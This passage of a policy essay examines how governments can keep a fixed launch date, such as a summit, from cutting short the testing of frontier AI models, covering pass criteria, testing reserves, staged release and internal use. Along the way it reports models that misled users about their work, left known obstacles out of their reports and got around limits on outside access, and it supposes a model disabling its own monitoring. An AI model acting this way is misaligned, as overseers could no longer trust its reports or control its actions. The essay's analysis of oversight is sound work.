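A project could evade the rule by changing other parts of the system while keeping the same weights. New tools, weaker filters or more computing time per answer can all make a model more dangerous, and the fingerprint of the weights would still match. The rule should therefore cover the whole system. It should also list the tests a project must complete, since otherwise a project could comply by freezing its model for ten weeks without testing it.

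### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a clinical trial unless its researchers registered their plan before the first patient joined. Without this rule, researchers could measure 20 things and report only the one that improved. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* similarly recommends that AI companies set risk thresholds beforehand and be ready to pause if the safeguards for a threshold aren't in place.

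The criteria have to cover unclear results. If the rule says only that a model with a serious flaw may not launch, the leader can point out that nobody has proved there is one. OpenAI's rule for its monitoring system instead requires staff to establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. A similar rule for the summit would count an unresolved serious finding as a failure. The drawback is that about two in three delays of this kind would turn out to have been unnecessary.

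A safety case puts the burden in the same place. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A project that can't explain why its monitor stopped doesn't yet have that argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.)

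Vague release criteria are easy to relax. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of highly capable models until the company has "sufficiently minimized" their risks, and its leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations. The company's head of safety systems gave no figure for the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. That model misled users about what it had done, among other faults. GPT-6.2, which replaced it, was still more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A published number would help outsiders tell whether GPT-6.2 had improved enough on GPT-6.1 or the company had accepted more of the fault.

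Even precise criteria fail if the project can repeat a test until the model passes. If a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing a noisy test, three attempts give it a 49% chance of passing at least once. The criteria should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the project to report all of them.

The owner can also rewrite the criteria. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, argues that the third version broke promises people had relied on. Anthropic dates version 3.2 to 29 April 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, exactly ten weeks later. A ten-week test could have begun under one version and finished under another. Some revisions are improvements.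 Version 3.2, for example, gave the trust that helps oversee Anthropic a say in choosing outside reviewers. A government could let owners revise their criteria and still protect a test in progress by judging each model under the criteria in force when the project froze it.

### Keeping weeks back for the testers

Training overruns usually shorten testing, so a project can reserve weeks that only the head of testing may use. Here, a four-week reserve would have meant freezing the model ten weeks before the summit, with less training. The follow-up to the same alarm on day 30 would then finish 15 days before the summit. About 70% of the time it would find no problem and the leader could launch at the summit, so a reserve is the best of these arrangements for a leader who strongly wants to do that. A reserve can't help once the model has been frozen too late.

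Spacecraft builders plan such reserves because launch dates for missions to other planets depend on the planets' positions. A reserve can still run out, as it did when NASA called off the March 2016 launch of its InSight Mars lander because an instrument leaked, although the next good opportunity was more than two years away.

People usually take reserved time by calling it slack. A training manager who is three weeks late will ask for three weeks that nobody seems to be using, and a leader who hears of four spare weeks may bring the launch forward. The project could make this harder by giving the testers work from the start. OpenAI began to move in this direction in November 2026. Apollo Research, which had three days with GPT-6 Astra, is placing a team of six inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety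 agreement with four firms* adds that METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Evaluators who already know how a model was trained should need less time to understand an odd result in week five.

### Releasing in steps

Drug trials start with a few dozen volunteers and expand to thousands only if the early results are good enough. Engineering firms use stage gates, which are reviews that a product must pass before it gets money for the next stage. Staged release applies the same idea to access, giving a model to a small group first and to more users only if the early results are good enough. No test programme finds everything, and the main advantage of staged release is that the first group can reveal faults that testing missed while they are still easy to fix.

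Whether a staged release helps in week six depends on the finding. Suppose the first group makes up 1% of eventual users and harm grows in proportion to use. A 31% risk for that group then carries less than half the expected harm of a 0.7% risk for everyone. This is a good argument for going ahead if the worry is that the model helps fraudsters forge documents, because the project can vet its first users. But a model that disables its own monitoring may cause serious trouble with only one user, so in that case even the first stage should wait.

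OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows a drawback of a cautious first step. On the company's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some attempts still succeeded, so OpenAI also relied on filters, monitoring and restricted access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these protections could mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

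The easiest way to undermine a staged release is to set the date of each step in advance. If vetted users get the model on 1 June and the public gets it on 1 July regardless of what happens in between, the government has two fixed launch dates instead of one. Publishing the weights at any step also ends the staged release.

### What to show at the summit

A government could allow demonstrations and research results at its summits but prohibit deployments. Before the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, for example, OpenAI (2025) prepared a report on the promises it had made at earlier summits, which gave it something to present without deploying anything. In the spring of 2026, the company announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Announcing such a result is impressive and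 does almost no harm, because mathematicians can check the proof without using the model.

The rule depends on how it defines deployment. An organiser might give 200 delegates accounts on the system and still call the event a demonstration. A workable definition would count an event as a demonstration only if nobody outside the project enters prompts and the computer has no connection to outside networks. The rule also needs a minimum testing period or published criteria, because it stops applying when the event ends. A leader could otherwise show the model on Friday and launch it on Monday with the finding still unresolved.

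Having a substitute ready to release directly addresses the leader's embarrassment. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference. The conference went ahead, and OpenAI used it to upgrade its cheaper Sol model to GPT-6.1, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*. The upgrade gave the company something new to show, though there is no sign that it had prepared Sol as a substitute.

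In the summit case, only 12 days separate the finding from the event. A substitute that takes three weeks to prepare therefore has to be prepared before anyone knows whether the project will need it, and most of the time the effort will seem wasted. The substitute must also have passed its own tests, because if staff rush out a second model when the first isn't ready, testing will have been shortened for both.

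### When officials start using the model first

A leader who can't launch at the summit might instead announce that the government is already using the model. This leaves the 31% risk in place, though it can look cautious because the public gets no access. Officials may also connect the model to files and systems that the public could not reach. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI considers the risk higher once its employees can give a model access to the wider internet, workplace messages and the company's code. Written rules may not apply, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* extends its risk process to internal use only "in some cases". The company's newer safety reviews do cover internal use.

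There is a good argument for some internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial in which a few employees used the model behind the Erdős result, which can work alone for very long periods. The model got around limits on its outside access and did other things that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew it, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the rest to be minor. The company then restored limited access.

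That was closely monitored use by people who could recognise a fault and were prepared to give up the model. A minister who asks an untested model to summarise diplomatic cables provides little evidence about its safety and puts the cables at risk. Taking the model away may also be hard. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, said that the company had withdrawn a "well loved system" although this set back its progress somewhat. A head of government who had come to rely on the model would probably be less willing to give it up.

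The simplest remedy is to count any use outside the test team as a deployment that has to pass its own tests. In the summit case, the testers would keep the model and the ministers would wait for it until at least day 70.

### What fixed dates are good for

These arrangements take some pressure off the launch date, but pressure can be useful. A date forces people to settle arguments, drop features nobody needs and ask for help early. The reactor companies' rush to meet the Fourth of July deadline is a good example. A date also exposes weak programmes, whose managers can otherwise claim for years that they are nearly ready. Suppose half of all programmes are weak, and 80% of the sound ones but only 20% of the weak ones can show a working system by the date. A programme that misses the date then has an 80% chance of being weak, up from 50%.

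A demonstration date would expose a failing programme just as well as a launch date, provided outsiders choose the tasks. This is the main advantage of allowing demonstrations at summits. A substitute announcement is less revealing, because a failing programme can use one to hide its problems. An event-based schedule with no dates reveals the least, since a careful project and one making no progress look the same from outside.

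The government can recover much of the benefit of a deadline by fixing dates for work other than the launch. It could set one date for the project to freeze its model and another for the testers to report what they have finished and what is still open. A reserve and a minimum testing period both fit between those dates. Staged release can also have scheduled reviews, as long as a review can end in refusal. These deadlines will still make people hurry, but if engineers rush to meet the freeze date and deliver a worse model, the testers then have ten weeks to find its faults.
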